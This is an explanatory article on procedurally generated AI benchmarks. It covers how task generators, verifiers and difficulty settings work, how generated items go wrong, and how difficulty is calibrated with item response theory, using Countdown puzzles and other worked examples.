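# Procedurally generated benchmarks with adjustable difficulty, and how they measure learning over time

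## What a task generator is and how it makes a test item

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use it to compare AI systems or to track one system as its developers change it. Most benchmarks are fixed, so every system answers the same questions. A procedurally generated benchmark instead uses a computer program to produce new questions on demand, with settings that make them easier or harder. Developers use such programs to train and test language models, and some researchers use them to measure whether an agent gets better at an unfamiliar task as it gains experience.

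Fixed benchmarks become less useful over time for two reasons. One is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test items or their answers. Language models learn from huge collections of internet text that include published tests, so a high score may reflect recall. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *ChainSearch* about research on MATH, a public set of mathematics problems. The set was online before developers trained the models under study, so an experiment meant to detect sound reasoning may partly detect remembered answers. To avoid this problem, they trained a very small model from scratch on generated puzzles.

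The other is saturation, when the best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for it in 60 text benchmarks. They used an index S = exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. They call saturation "high" when S is at least 0.7, which means that the gap is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 met this threshold. The index doesn't measure how close the scores are to 100 percent, so the 29 may include tests on which the leading models have similar, middling scores. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a better kind of model can end it.

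Two common precautions made little difference in their data. Benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, though only four were private, and the 14 benchmarks built from templates did not differ significantly from the other 46. Saturation was more consistently associated with a benchmark's age and with having few test items. Unlike either precaution, a task generator can keep supplying new questions and make them harder.

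### The parts of a generator

A task generator is a program that produces test items from a random seed and a set of parameters. The seed is a number that determines the program's random choices, so the same seed and parameters always produce the same item. A single item or game world is called an instance. Each combination of parameters is a difficulty setting, and the generator can produce many instances at each setting. The verifier is a program that checks an answer or scores an outcome without human judgment.

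The word "level" can mean an instance, as it does in Procgen, a suite of generated video games. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean a difficulty setting.

Suppose an agent gets ten attempts at a game whose rules it has to discover. Each attempt, from the start to the reset, is an episode. The ten together are a run, a series of episodes across which the agent may keep what it has learned. An agent that forgets everything at each reset can still do well in a single episode, but it will do no better in the tenth than in the first, except by luck. A learning curve plots performance against episodes, actions or time.

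An agent can store what it learns in its weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts, or in some form of memory. In-context adaptation is improvement that comes from what the agent remembers while its weights stay unchanged. In a language model, this adaptation depends heavily on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A curriculum is a sequence of tasks ordered by difficulty, either fixed in advance or adapted to the learner.

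The original papers use some terms differently. Alchemy and AdA, two projects on reinforcement-learning agents, call an episode a "trial" and a run an "episode", while Learn2Play Bench calls a run a "trial".

### From parameters to a stored item

Generation starts with choosing parameters. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025), a library of more than 100 generators, distinguishes parameters that set difficulty, structure and style. Its shortest-path task, for example, takes the number of rows and columns in a grid (five to eight by default) and the share of blocked cells (0.4).

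The program then samples from the seed. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) generates problems in which new arguments can overturn an earlier conclusion. It defines this step as a function, x = G(τ, ℓ, p, c, s), where τ is one of twelve tasks, ℓ is one of fifteen configurations, p and c set how preferences between arguments count, and s is the seed. Changing only s gives another instance of the same kind. The team fixed a set of 1,440 instances, two for each combination of τ, ℓ, p and c, so that everyone can compare models on identical items, but the same code can still generate new ones.

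Sampling produces a candidate item. A check must then establish that the candidate is solvable and well posed, meaning that the question as worded determines which answers are correct. In ArgGYM, a set of tests confirms that the candidate contains the kind of reasoning the task is about, a symbolic engine computes the correct result, and the program rejects any candidate that fails. An item without a solution can still be valid if "no solution" is a permitted answer. In the shortest-path task, for example, the correct answer for a grid without a route is "infeasible".

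After the check, the program renders the instance as text or as a world an agent can move through. *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026), a collection of 50 generators, keeps the underlying data separate from the wording, so the same instance can appear in several formats.

Last, the program stores what the verifier will need. A sample item from Stojanovski and colleagues is a four-by-four sudoku with four digits given and twelve cells empty. The record holds the puzzle, the completed grid, the number of empty cells and the range from which the program drew that number. The four given digits determine the other twelve, so the verifier can compare an answer with the stored grid. Many tasks have no single right answer, so comparing with one stored answer isn't enough. Sileo and colleagues store one standard answer for training, but their scorers accept any valid one. The scorers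 execute proposed plans, compile proposed proofs, and run proposed programs on test cases.

### Ways to build an instance

A generator can avoid searching for a solution by starting from one and building the problem backwards. To make a system of equations, Sileo and colleagues first choose whole-number values for the unknowns and then write equations that those values satisfy. For problems about simplifying an expression, they start from the simplified form and apply the steps in reverse. The method guarantees that a solution exists, but not that it is the only one, or that the shortest solution takes as many steps as the program used to make the puzzle, since some of those steps may cancel out.

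A generator can also work in the opposite order, sampling a problem and then solving it. For its planning tasks, *Reasoning Core* generates a world with objects, actions and a goal, then uses an exact search to find a shortest plan. For games, the program generates the rules and the starting position, computes the outcome of every line of play, and keeps only positions with a unique best move. This approach gives tight control over what counts as correct, but the solver must finish in reasonable time and many candidates are discarded.

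Templates are simpler. The author writes a problem once with gaps for names, numbers or objects, and the program fills them. In a puzzle about truth-tellers and liars, for example, the program can call the two groups sages and fools and name the characters Zoey and Riley without changing the logic. Templates can produce many instances, but the number of different problems stays close to the number of templates unless the program also varies the logical structure.

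A generator can also hide a rule that the solver has to infer. One item in *Reasoning Gym* shows three rows of digits before and after an unstated change, in this case a shift of three places to the left, and the solver must apply the same change to a fourth row. Another describes a detector that lights up when certain objects touch it, and the solver must work out from earlier trials whether a new combination will light it up. These text puzzles include all the evidence, but in a game the agent has to gather it by acting, which makes hidden rules useful for measuring learning across episodes.

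Finally, a language model can write the task as code. Stojanovski and colleagues describe the Absolute Zero Reasoner, a 2025 system that proposes its own programming tasks and uses a code executor to validate each proposal and verify the answers. Because no human writes the tasks, the check matters more. Executing a program can show that it runs and what it returns, but not that a written description matches it.

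### Countdown from start to finish

Countdown is a number puzzle from television in which the player combines several given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. According to Alliot's *(The Final) Countdown* (2015), it began on French television in 1972 and reached Britain in 1982. It is now a common exercise for language models.

The parameters are the count of numbers, the range from which they come, the range of the target and the permitted operations. The designer must also decide whether players have to use every number. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), the player must use each number exactly once, whereas *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) has each number used at most once. Nwadike and colleagues also let players leave numbers unused, and they require every intermediate result to be a positive whole number.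 One of their puzzles has the inputs 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425. A solution is 10 × 50 = 500, then 500 − 75 = 425. This would be wrong under the "exactly once" rule because it leaves 3, 6 and one of the 10s unused.

In one task, the solver must combine four numbers with arithmetic, using each at most once, to reach a target. Suppose the seed produces the numbers 86, 28, 13 and 31 and the target 96, an example from *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning*. The program then checks whether a solution exists. It picks two of the numbers, applies an operation, replaces them with the result, and repeats until one number remains. When a path fails, it returns to the last choice and tries another. There are 6 possible pairs at the first step, 3 at the second and 1 at the third, with 4 operations for each pair, which makes 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 paths. One of them is 86 + 28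 = 114, 31 − 13 = 18, 114 − 18 = 96, so the instance passes the check.

Alliot derives the general formula for n numbers, n! × (n − 1)! × 2^(n−1), which gives 2,764,800 for six numbers. His plain search still solved all 13,243 number sets of the television game in 160 seconds, and a version that skips collections of numbers it has already processed took 26 seconds. With eight numbers, the faster version took 1.2 seconds per set and the plain one about a minute. Checking by exhaustive search is therefore fast for the usual puzzles but soon becomes slow as more numbers are added.

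The program could avoid a search by working backward, combining 86, 28, 13 and 31 at random and using the result as the target if it falls in the right range. This method is useful when most targets are unreachable. In the television game, no choice of four numbers can make more than 159 of the 899 targets from 101 to 999, so a program that drew four such numbers and a target independently would discard most of its candidates. However, working backward favours targets that many expressions produce.

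The generator renders the item in a sentence or two that state the numbers, the target and the rule. The verifier needs to store only the numbers and the target, because it can check the rest by arithmetic. The checking rule in *Breaking Diffusion* (2026) requires every equation to be valid, every operand to be an input number or an earlier result, and the last result to equal the target. A solver may therefore take any route to the target. As worded, though, the rule lets a solver use the same input twice, so a verifier also has to cross off each number once it is used.

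### How many puzzles there are

Stojanovski and colleagues write that procedural generation ensures "no two generated instances are identical", but how far this holds depends on the task's settings. For Countdown, Faro and colleagues give one example setting with four numbers from 1 to 10 and targets from 20 to 100, and another with six numbers from 1 to 100 and targets from 100 to 1,000. The first allows far fewer distinct items, so repeats are more likely.

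The order of the numbers does not matter and numbers may repeat, so there are C(n + k − 1, k) possible sets of k numbers chosen from n. The small setting has C(13, 4) = 715 sets and 81 targets, which gives 715 × 81 = 57,915 combinations. The large setting has C(105, 6) = 1,609,344,100 sets and 901 targets, which gives about 1.45 × 10^12 combinations.

| Setting | Number sets | Targets | Combinations |
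|---|---|---|---|
| Four numbers from 1 to 10, targets 20 to 100 | 715 | 81 | 57,915 |
| Six numbers from 1 to 100, targets 100 to 1,000 | 1,609,344,100 | 901 | about 1.45 × 10^12 |

Puzzles start to repeat long before the number of draws reaches these totals. If the program draws each number and the target at random, a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 250 draws in the small setting and about 1.4 million in the large one. Training sets are often big enough for this to matter. *Breaking Diffusion* and *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* each use 500,000 Countdown puzzles for training, with input numbers well above ten. A set of that size would be more than eight times the number of possible puzzles in the small setting, so it would almost certainly already contain any "new" test item.

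Some of the combinations are also unsolvable. Four ones can make nothing larger than 4, so all 81 puzzles with that set are impossible. Alliot checked every case with six numbers from 1 to 100 and targets from 101 to 999, which took twelve hours on a computing cluster, and found 91.86 percent solvable. The television game has 11,905,457 combinations, of which 91.2 percent are solvable. (Nwadike and colleagues put the number of solvable instances at roughly 12 million, which is closer to the total.) The share depends heavily on how many numbers the player gets. In *Phase transition in the Countdown problem*, Lacasa and Luque (2012) found that the chance of a solution rises sharply once the set reaches a threshold size.

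### How generation goes wrong

Test items can be wrong even when a program generates them. To look for faults, Sileo and colleagues had language models review the generators' code and attempt easy sample items, and people then reproduced each suspected fault by hand. The team confirmed serious defects in 13 of the 105 generators in Reasoning Gym and in nine generators of SynLogic, a collection of logic games, all affecting the default settings. The counts are convincing evidence that such faults are common, but they can't be used to rank the libraries, because the team had been repairing its own collection throughout development and examined the other two only afterwards, without blinding.

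Some instances contain contradictions. In SynLogic's version of futoshiki, a grid puzzle with inequality signs between cells, the program built a correct grid and then chose the direction of each sign at random, regardless of the numbers on either side. With four signs, the stored solution satisfies all of them in only one case in sixteen. A geometry task in Reasoning Gym could describe a convex polygon with an interior angle above 180 degrees, which cannot exist. Faults like these cause correct responses to be marked wrong. Failing an impossible item is also no evidence about a model's ability, which was the point at issue in a 2025 dispute over River Crossing puzzles.

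Duplicates are harder to catch when they are not exact. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of two puzzles with the target 202, one with the inputs 1, 2, 6, 8, 25, 50 and the other with 2, 3, 6, 8, 25, 50. A program that compares the inputs will find them different, but 2 + (8 × 25) solves both puzzles. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test, the test measures memory. They therefore put all puzzles with the same target in the same set, either training or test. Even neighbouring targets tend to need different solutions. For example, with the inputs 1, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 100, the stored solution for 101 takes one step and the one for 103 takes five.

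Other faults are in the verifier. In one Reasoning Gym task, the solver must find an input that makes a program return a given output. Several inputs may work, but the verifier only compares the answer with a stored example instead of running the program on it. SynLogic's minesweeper task is to list every cell that must hold a mine, but the stored list contains only those that the simplest rule of deduction reveals, so a solver who reasons further loses credit. Sileo and colleagues recommend either a convention that leaves one correct answer, such as the first in alphabetical order, or a verifier that compares meanings. Verifiers can also be too lenient. In a task about whether a simulated pattern of cells halts, a bug gave full marks to any answer that was not blank.

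Regularities in the items can also let a model take a shortcut. If most answers in a yes-or-no task are "yes", a model can score well without reading the question. To detect this, Sileo and colleagues suggest checking whether a crude predictor that uses only answer frequencies, single words, length or formatting beats chance. Individual items can also have shortcuts. In the published sample of the detector puzzle, the final question is about a yellow rubber cylinder, and the first line of evidence already shows that this object turns the light on. *Breaking Diffusion* illustrates Countdown with the numbers 97, 38, 3 and 17 and the target 14, and solves it in three steps: 97 − 38 = 59, 59 − 17 = 42, 42 ÷ 3 = 14. The paper's rule for a correct answer also allows the one-step solution 17 − 3 = 14.

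Automatic tests catch part of this. Every generator in *Reasoning Core* has a routine that checks, among other things, that the stored answer earns full credit and that answers taken from other items do not all pass. Sileo and colleagues note that such a routine cannot show that the answer is right. To check that, Deveci and colleagues used a separately written argumentation engine to recompute the stored results for their queries about which claims stand. The two engines agreed on all 11,400 evaluations. Rescoring the audited models with the second engine changed no overall score by more than 0.1 percentage points.

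## Setting and checking the difficulty of generated items

A generator can produce correct, solvable items with the wrong difficulty labels. Designers pick a parameter because they expect it to make items harder, and a label such as "hard" reflects only that expectation. Testing the expectation requires a separate measurement, which can come from the item itself, test results or human solvers.

### Features that change difficulty and features that should not

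Psychologists worked on this problem before AI researchers did. In automatic item generation, a program writes questions for human tests, mostly of reasoning and memory. The field takes two terms from the psychologist Sidney Irvine, as *Introducing a Computerized Figural Memory Test Based on Automatic Item Generation* explains. Radicals are features that change an item's difficulty, and incidentals are surface features that should not affect it.

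*Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* (Jahn, Jendryczko and Nussbeck, 2026) gives the example of a test in which people memorise a list of numbers. The number of digits is the radical, because three-digit numbers are harder to remember than two-digit ones. The particular numbers and their order are incidentals, so 46, 73 and 91 should be about as hard as any other list of three two-digit numbers. Even this simple test has to restrict which numbers it uses, because numbers like 11 and 222 are unusually easy to memorise.

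In a task generator, the parameters should control the features that affect difficulty (radicals), and the seed should vary only those that don't (incidentals). This is hard to arrange. In Countdown, for example, the seed picks the target, and neighbouring targets can need solutions of very different lengths. A difficulty setting therefore describes an average over many instances, and a single instance may be much easier or harder.

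Stojanovski and colleagues gave Reasoning Gym difficulty parameters such as the number of nodes in a graph, the degree of a polynomial and the length of a word. Structural parameters include the number of dimensions, the types of constraint and the depth of a proof. Stylistic parameters, such as variable names, number formats and the framing of the problem, "vary presentation without affecting difficulty". The difficulty parameters correspond to radicals and the stylistic ones to incidentals. Structural parameters can be either, since a deeper proof is a different problem and usually a harder one.

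Designers can't assume, without testing, that a change in presentation leaves a task equally difficult for a language model just because the underlying problem stays the same. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026), a set of 37 generated grid-world tasks, gave language models the same game states either as a grid of text characters or as a description in sentences. On a scale from 0 for random play to 1 for a strong reference program, Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, scored 0.228 with the grid and 0.181 with the sentences, although the rules and seeds were identical. Switching formats is a bigger change than renaming a variable, so this result doesn't show that renaming affects difficulty.

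### One control or several

Most tasks have several parameters that might affect difficulty, and a designer can tie them together or leave them separate. In Reasoning Core, Sileo and colleagues use a single decimal number to set the proof depth, the number of variables, the length of the plan and any other parameters that matter for the task. Many of these must be whole numbers, so the generator uses stochastic rounding. If the number implies a depth of 2.3, the generator uses depth 2 with probability 0.7 and depth 3 with probability 0.3. The average depth is then 2.3, and average difficulty can change smoothly. In a later version, Sileo and colleagues describe a function that computes the parameter values from this number. Users can go beyond the levels the designers tried because they aren't limited to a fixed list of presets. By convention, every generator stays practical up to level 5.

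To check the difficulty control, the team gave GPT-5 200 items per task at level 0 and 200 at level 5. As intended, the model failed more often at level 5 "for most tasks". Comparing two levels can't show whether difficulty rises steadily between them. With a single control, it is also impossible to tell why a model failed, because proof depth and the number of variables may have increased together.

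*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) asks an agent to fill in the empty cells of a grid, such as a timetable with five days and seven periods. Each empty cell comes with 25 candidates, only one of which is correct. Some of the wrong candidates break a rule about that cell, such as a price limit, so the agent can exclude them without looking at the rest of the grid. Others, called decoys, obey the cell's rule but make it impossible to satisfy a limit on the whole grid, such as total cost. The number of empty cells is meant to control how long the task takes, and the total number of decoys how hard it is.

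Yang and colleagues tested each control with the other held fixed. With no decoys, increasing the number of empty cells from one to 21 raised the number of steps roughly in proportion for three Qwen3.5 models. With 15 empty cells, increasing the number of decoys from zero to 25 lowered all three models' scores. Both controls therefore work as intended, but they are less independent than the paper suggests. In its results for individual models, scores also fall as the number of empty cells rises, so the control for length affects difficulty too.

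The arithmetic of the task explains part of this. In one of the paper's examples, five empty cells share 15 decoys, split 7, 5, 2, 1 and 0. An agent that has excluded every other wrong candidate has 8, 6, 3, 2 and 1 options left, which makes 8 × 6 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 288 possible grids, only one of them correct. With three decoys in each cell, there would be 4^5 = 1,024 grids, and with all 15 in one cell, there would be 16. A good agent reasons about the totals instead of trying every grid, so these counts don't measure difficulty directly, but they show how much items can vary when both settings are the same. The benchmark's 324 items include only six for each combination of settings, one from each subject area, so one more success raises a combination's average by about 17 percentage points.

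### Difficulty computed from the item

A measure computed from the item is available before anyone attempts it. One of the earliest such measures for machine intelligence is the C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo developed in the late 1990s. The solver continues a series of letters, and the difficulty of an item comes from Levin complexity, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin. For a series x, the definition considers every program p that prints it:

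Kt(x) = min over p of [length(p) + log₂ time(p)]

Suppose one program for a series is 20 bits long and runs for 1,024 steps, while another is 25 bits long and runs for 8. Adding each program's length to the base-2 logarithm of its running time gives 20 + 10 = 30 and 25 + 3 = 28, so the complexity is 28 unless some other program has a lower total. Because the total includes time, a search that tries programs in order of their totals is guaranteed to find the lowest. Without the time term, the definition would become Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute in general.

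The measure suits tasks in which the solver has to find a hidden rule, since it describes how complex that rule is. However, its value depends on the programming language, and the choice of language can matter a great deal for a series of a dozen letters. The measure also describes an ideal search through programs, and a given solver may work in a completely different way.

*ClassicLogic* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026) measures a logic puzzle's difficulty by the techniques it requires. It covers sudoku and three related number puzzles, and gives each technique a depth based on how many layers of simpler techniques it combines. The most basic sudoku technique is to rule out a known digit for the other cells in its row, column and box. A "naked pair" builds on this. If two cells in a row can hold only the same two digits, the solver can rule those digits out for the rest of the row.

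To make a puzzle, the program starts from a completed grid and tries removing clues one at a time. It keeps a removal only if an unrestricted solver confirms that the puzzle still has exactly one solution and a second solver, restricted to techniques up to the target depth, can still finish it. The second check limits how hard a puzzle can be, but a puzzle can still be easier than the target, so the program also stores the smallest set of techniques that each finished puzzle needs. It then makes further puzzles by rotating or reflecting the grid and by swapping digits. These changes are incidentals in the strictest sense because they preserve every step of the logic.

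Shahid and Rothe tested their difficulty labels on 99 sudokus, 33 in each of three categories. Their own solver applied an average of 5.4, 12.8 and 24.7 techniques to the easy, moderate and hard puzzles. This agreement is partly built in, because the same list of techniques defined the categories. A standard constraint solver that didn't use the list gives better evidence. It took an average of 2.1, 15.8 and 75.6 milliseconds, with little overlap between categories. The reported rank correlation of 0.98 looks too high, since the correlation can't exceed about 0.94 with three equal categories unless many solving times are tied, but the order is clear from the averages. The test establishes difficulty only for a search program, since it didn't include people or language models.

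Waugh (2026), in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, compared several measures with the results of 51 language models. People made these 300 puzzles, but any generator that stores solutions could compute the same measures. The obvious candidate, the number of moves in the solution, explained only 9 percent of the variation in how many models solved a puzzle. The type of puzzle explained 24 percent. The best single measure was how far a standard compression program could shrink the list of moves, which explained 39 percent. Waugh's interpretation is that a repetitive solution is easier because a model can extend a pattern it has already found, while an irregular one needs a new decision at each step. (The paper calls the repetitive solutions "high ratio", although by its own definition, compressed size divided by original size, their ratio is low.)

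With compression, grid area and puzzle type together, the figure reached 62 percent, leaving over a third unexplained. For 49 percent of the puzzles, no model found the solution, so the results can't distinguish those that are slightly too hard from those that are hopeless. Compression programs also tend to shrink long texts more than short ones, so the measure partly reflects length.

### Difficulty estimated from results

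The alternative is to let solvers attempt the items and work backwards from their results. Item response theory, the standard framework for this in human testing, gives the probability that a solver with ability θ succeeds on an item with difficulty b:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, P is 50 percent. The discrimination a sets how sharply P changes with the gap between them. The simplest version, the Rasch model, sets a = 1 for every item. Only the gap matters, so adding 2 to every ability and every difficulty would leave every prediction unchanged. Researchers must therefore fix the zero point by convention, and they can compare two tests only if the tests share some items or solvers.

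Estimating b item by item takes many attempts at each item, which is impractical for a generator that may use an item once and discard it. The linear logistic test model gets around this by making difficulty a sum of feature effects:

b = q₁η₁ + q₂η₂ + … + qₘηₘ

q is the amount of each feature in an item, and η is the effect of that feature. After estimating these effects from a sample of items, researchers can predict the difficulty of an item that nobody has seen.

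This Countdown example uses invented effects, with a = 1 for both items. An item with three numbers from a narrow range has b = −1.0. Each extra number adds 0.8 to b, and a wider range adds 0.5. A four-number item from the narrow range has b = −1.0 + 0.8 = −0.2, and a six-number item from the wider range has b = −1.0 + 3 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.9. For an agent with θ = 1, the four-number item gives P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)), or 77 percent, and the six-number item gives P = 1 / (1 + exp(0.9)), or 29 percent.

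| Numbers in the item | Narrow range: b | Narrow range: solved | Wide range: b | Wide range: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.0 | 88% | −0.5 | 82% |
| 4 | −0.2 | 77% | 0.3 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 60% | 1.1 | 48% |
| 6 | 1.4 | 40% | 1.9 | 29% |

Each extra number raises b by the same amount but lowers the success rate by a different amount. In the narrow range, adding the fourth number lowers the agent's success rate by 11 percentage points, and adding the fifth lowers it by 17. Equal changes in a parameter can therefore produce unequal changes in the score even when the model is exactly right. With a = 2, the agent would solve 92 percent of the four-number narrow items and 14 percent of the six-number wide ones, so the same two settings would separate agents more sharply.

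In *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*, Loe, Sun and colleagues (2018) generated number series such as 1, 2, 4, 7, where the next number is 11 because the gap grows by one each time. They described each series by the mental operations it seemed to require, such as noticing that two series alternate or that the size of the gap is changing. After 570 people had taken the tests, the researchers removed six items whose difficulty differed between groups of test-takers and estimated the difficulty of the rest with the Rasch model. A sum of five effects explained 69 percent of the variance in difficulty, and changing gaps added the most difficulty.

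The other 31 percent shows that a generator can produce items whose difficulty the formula doesn't predict. Items from the same template usually had similar difficulties, but one was much harder than the rest and several were much easier. When Loe and colleagues added an error term to let individual items differ from the formula's prediction, the fit improved greatly. They had also let the generator vary the arithmetic operations freely, assuming that simple arithmetic would hardly affect difficulty for adults.

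Other generators have predicted difficulty more accurately. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a critical review, reports correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 between predicted and estimated difficulty for a family of generators tested on 120 to 320 items each. Those generators combine a theory of the task with restrictions that keep out unwanted variation. The features also have to be able to make items hard enough. *Automatic Generation of Number Series Reasoning Items of High Difficulty* describes a generator that made its series harder by including fractions and square roots.

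### What human solvers add

Item response models work with results from any kind of solver. A difficulty scale based on human results doesn't depend on the AI systems under test, so it doesn't change when those systems improve. But human results are expensive to collect. Loe and colleagues needed hundreds of people to calibrate 49 items, and Reasoning Gym has over 100 generators with several parameters each. Waugh's puzzles have no human baseline.

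A generator makes calibration somewhat easier, because researchers can calibrate a setting without calibrating each item. Jahn and colleagues demonstrated this with figumem, a generated memory test. A person sees 20 small framed figures for one minute, then chooses each figure's frame from four options. In the easiest setting, the frames differ in shape. In the middle setting, some frames share a shape and differ only in which line is missing. In the hardest, some figures are also near-copies that differ in rotation or in the position of a gap. The seed determines which figure goes in which frame, where it appears and which wrong options accompany it.

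One group of 208 people all saw the same nine items. In another group of 204, each person saw nine items that nobody else did, or about 1,800 in total. The first group remembered an average of 11.1, 9.4 and 7.4 frames in the three settings, and the second remembered 11.3, 9.7 and 7.7. Both groups' averages followed the intended order of difficulty, and the two groups differed by no more than 0.3 frames in any setting. This is good evidence that the settings, rather than the particular items, determined average difficulty.

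Items at the same setting could still differ in difficulty. Jahn and colleagues estimated that incidentals contributed little variance, but the estimate is imprecise because each setting had only three shared items. In the easiest setting, the plausible range for this variance ran from 0.01 to 4.8, compared with a variance between people of about 6.8. An earlier analysis of the same 208 people found that two items from the middle setting differed by 1.11 frames on average, nearly two-thirds of the gap between the easy and middle settings.

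The study also found that raising the difficulty can change what a test measures. Ability in the easiest setting accounted for about 91 percent of the stable differences between people in the middle setting, but only about 52 percent in the hardest. Someone who is good at remembering distinct shapes isn't necessarily good at telling rotated copies apart. The average scores of 11, 9 and 7 don't show this change in what the test measures.

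An item's difficulty for humans also depends on who is tested. Most of the figumem participants were university students in their early twenties. Loe and colleagues recruited their participants online and left out two of the thirteen kinds of series because they were too easy for adults, though they might not have been too easy for young children.

### How well presets hold up

Designers of AI benchmarks rarely have human data or an item response model, and usually check their difficulty settings by running a few agents. Agentick has four presets, from "easy" to "expert", which change several parameters at once. In an obstacle-avoidance task, for example, the higher presets have more and faster obstacles and a larger grid. Berseth ran four agents on all 37 tasks, with 25 seeds for each task and preset. The agents were GPT-5 mini, a low-cost OpenAI model; Qwen3.5-4B; a version of Qwen3.5-4B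 fine-tuned on 250,000 example moves from the reference programs; and an agent trained from scratch with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | .494 | .332 | .223 | .189 |
| PPO | .606 | .277 | .160 | .104 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | .445 | .259 | .110 | .098 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | .647 | .467 | .369 | .303 |
| Mean | .548 | .334 | .215 | .173 |

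Success fell at every step for every agent, which supports the overall order of the presets. But the steps are uneven, with the mean dropping by .214 from easy to medium and only .042 from hard to expert. The unmodified Qwen model's last drop, .012, is small enough to be chance. These figures are averages over 37 tasks, so individual tasks could still have presets in the wrong order. In five of the reasoning tasks, GPT-5 mini and two other small commercial models had no successes on "hard", so no "expert" setting could lower their scores.

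PPO beats GPT-5 mini on the easy preset and loses to it on the other three. This can't happen in the Rasch model, where the more able solver has the better chance on every item. The likely reason is that "PPO" is 148 agents, one trained for each combination of task and preset. A harder preset makes the game harder for those agents to learn as well as to play, whereas GPT-5 mini had no training on any of the games.

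Deveci and colleagues are more cautious about ArgGYM, describing its fifteen configurations as "increasing structural richness rather than calibrated difficulty". Later configurations have longer chains of reasoning, more competing arguments and more distractors, and success rates do fall across them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for instance, solved 57.5 percent of items in the first five configurations and 35.0 percent in the last five. Each of those figures pools 480 items, but a single configuration has only 96, so a difference of a few points between neighbouring configurations would be weak evidence of which is harder.

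ArgGYM also has a parameter outside this sequence that affects difficulty about as much. It sets whether the strength of each conflicting argument depends on its last uncertain step or its weakest one. Qwen3.8-27B solved 51.1 percent of items under the first rule and 27.2 percent under the second. That 23.9-point drop is slightly larger than the 21.3 points it lost between the first five configurations and the last five. The choice of rule is therefore a radical by the definition used in human testing, although the designers treated it as a variation in the kind of problem.

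Faro and colleagues go further and assume that difficulty is usually not monotonic in a generator's parameters, so raising a parameter doesn't always make the task harder. They write that combinations of parameters "can interact in complex ways" and that what counts as hard depends on the model. Their training method therefore measures a setting's difficulty by the model's recent success rate. To report results, they still sort their test settings into easy, medium and hard by a rule of thumb for each task.

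A parameter's effect on difficulty may not be monotonic, and it can depend on another parameter. In Countdown, suppose players may leave numbers unused, and the generator adds two numbers to a four-number item while keeping the target. Every solution to the original item still works, and the new numbers will often create more. The item may then become easier for a player who needs only one solution, and the invented effect of +0.8 per number would have the wrong sign. Under the "exactly once" rule, the old solutions no longer count, so the same change can make the item harder.

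### Why solvers disagree about what is hard

Adding numbers to a Countdown item affects a search program and a person differently. Going from four numbers to six multiplies the number of paths in a plain exhaustive search by 2,400, regardless of how many reach the target, and the program's work grows with the size of that search space. For a person, the difficulty comes from holding intermediate results in mind and from arithmetic that is awkward to do mentally. People therefore find 100 easier to work with than 97, while the program handles both equally fast.

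In figumem, the middle and hardest settings are difficult because people confuse similar pictures. A program that stores the 20 pairs in a table would get full marks in all three settings. Fractions and square roots make a number series harder for people, perhaps because they have had less practice with them, but add almost no work for a program with exact arithmetic. A program can easily spell a word of any length backwards, but long words are harder for language models because they usually receive text in chunks of several letters.

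In Waugh's Pencil Puzzle Bench, a constraint solver found the unique solution to all 62,231 puzzles in the full collection, while the 51 language models left about half of the 300 test puzzles unsolved. The milliseconds of solver time that separated Shahid and Rothe's easy sudokus from their hard ones may therefore be a poor guide to which puzzles a language model will fail.

A set of items has no fixed difficulty even for a single language model, because the model's score also depends on its harness and training. In Agentick, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.023 when it had to choose each move immediately and 0.228 when the harness prompted it to reason first. After fine-tuning on the 250,000 example moves, it scored 0.447 without the reasoning step and 0.444 with it. Difficulty estimates based on the first score would have been far too high for the other three conditions.

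## Keeping a test informative as systems improve

A difficulty setting that distinguishes between today's systems may be too easy for next year's. Raising the generator's difficulty parameters delays saturation as long as some tested systems still fail at the higher settings.

### The 50% difficulty point

Raising the range of difficulty makes old and new average scores hard to compare, because an average depends on which settings go into it. Testers can instead report the difficulty at which an agent succeeds half the time, which they find by running the agent at several settings and plotting its success rate against difficulty.

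The curves below are invented examples for two agents on a generator with twelve difficulty settings. Both curves follow the item response formula with a = 1.5, and each setting counts as one unit of difficulty.

| Setting | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| 4 | 95.3% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 50.0% | 98.9% |
| 7 | 18.2% | 95.3% |
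| 8 | 4.7% | 81.8% |
| 9 | 1.1% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18.2% |
| 11 | 0.1% | 4.7% |
| 12 | 0.0% | 1.1% |

On a test that covers only settings 1 to 4, A averages 98.5 percent and B 100.0 percent. With 200 items, A would miss about three and B probably none, a difference that could easily be chance. A solves half the items at setting 6 and B solves half at setting 9, so B still solves nearly every item at setting 6.

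An average over all twelve settings would also show the gap, at 45.8 percent against 70.8. But if the tester added twelve harder settings, the averages would drop to 22.9 and 35.4 percent even though neither agent had changed, while the 50% points would stay the same.

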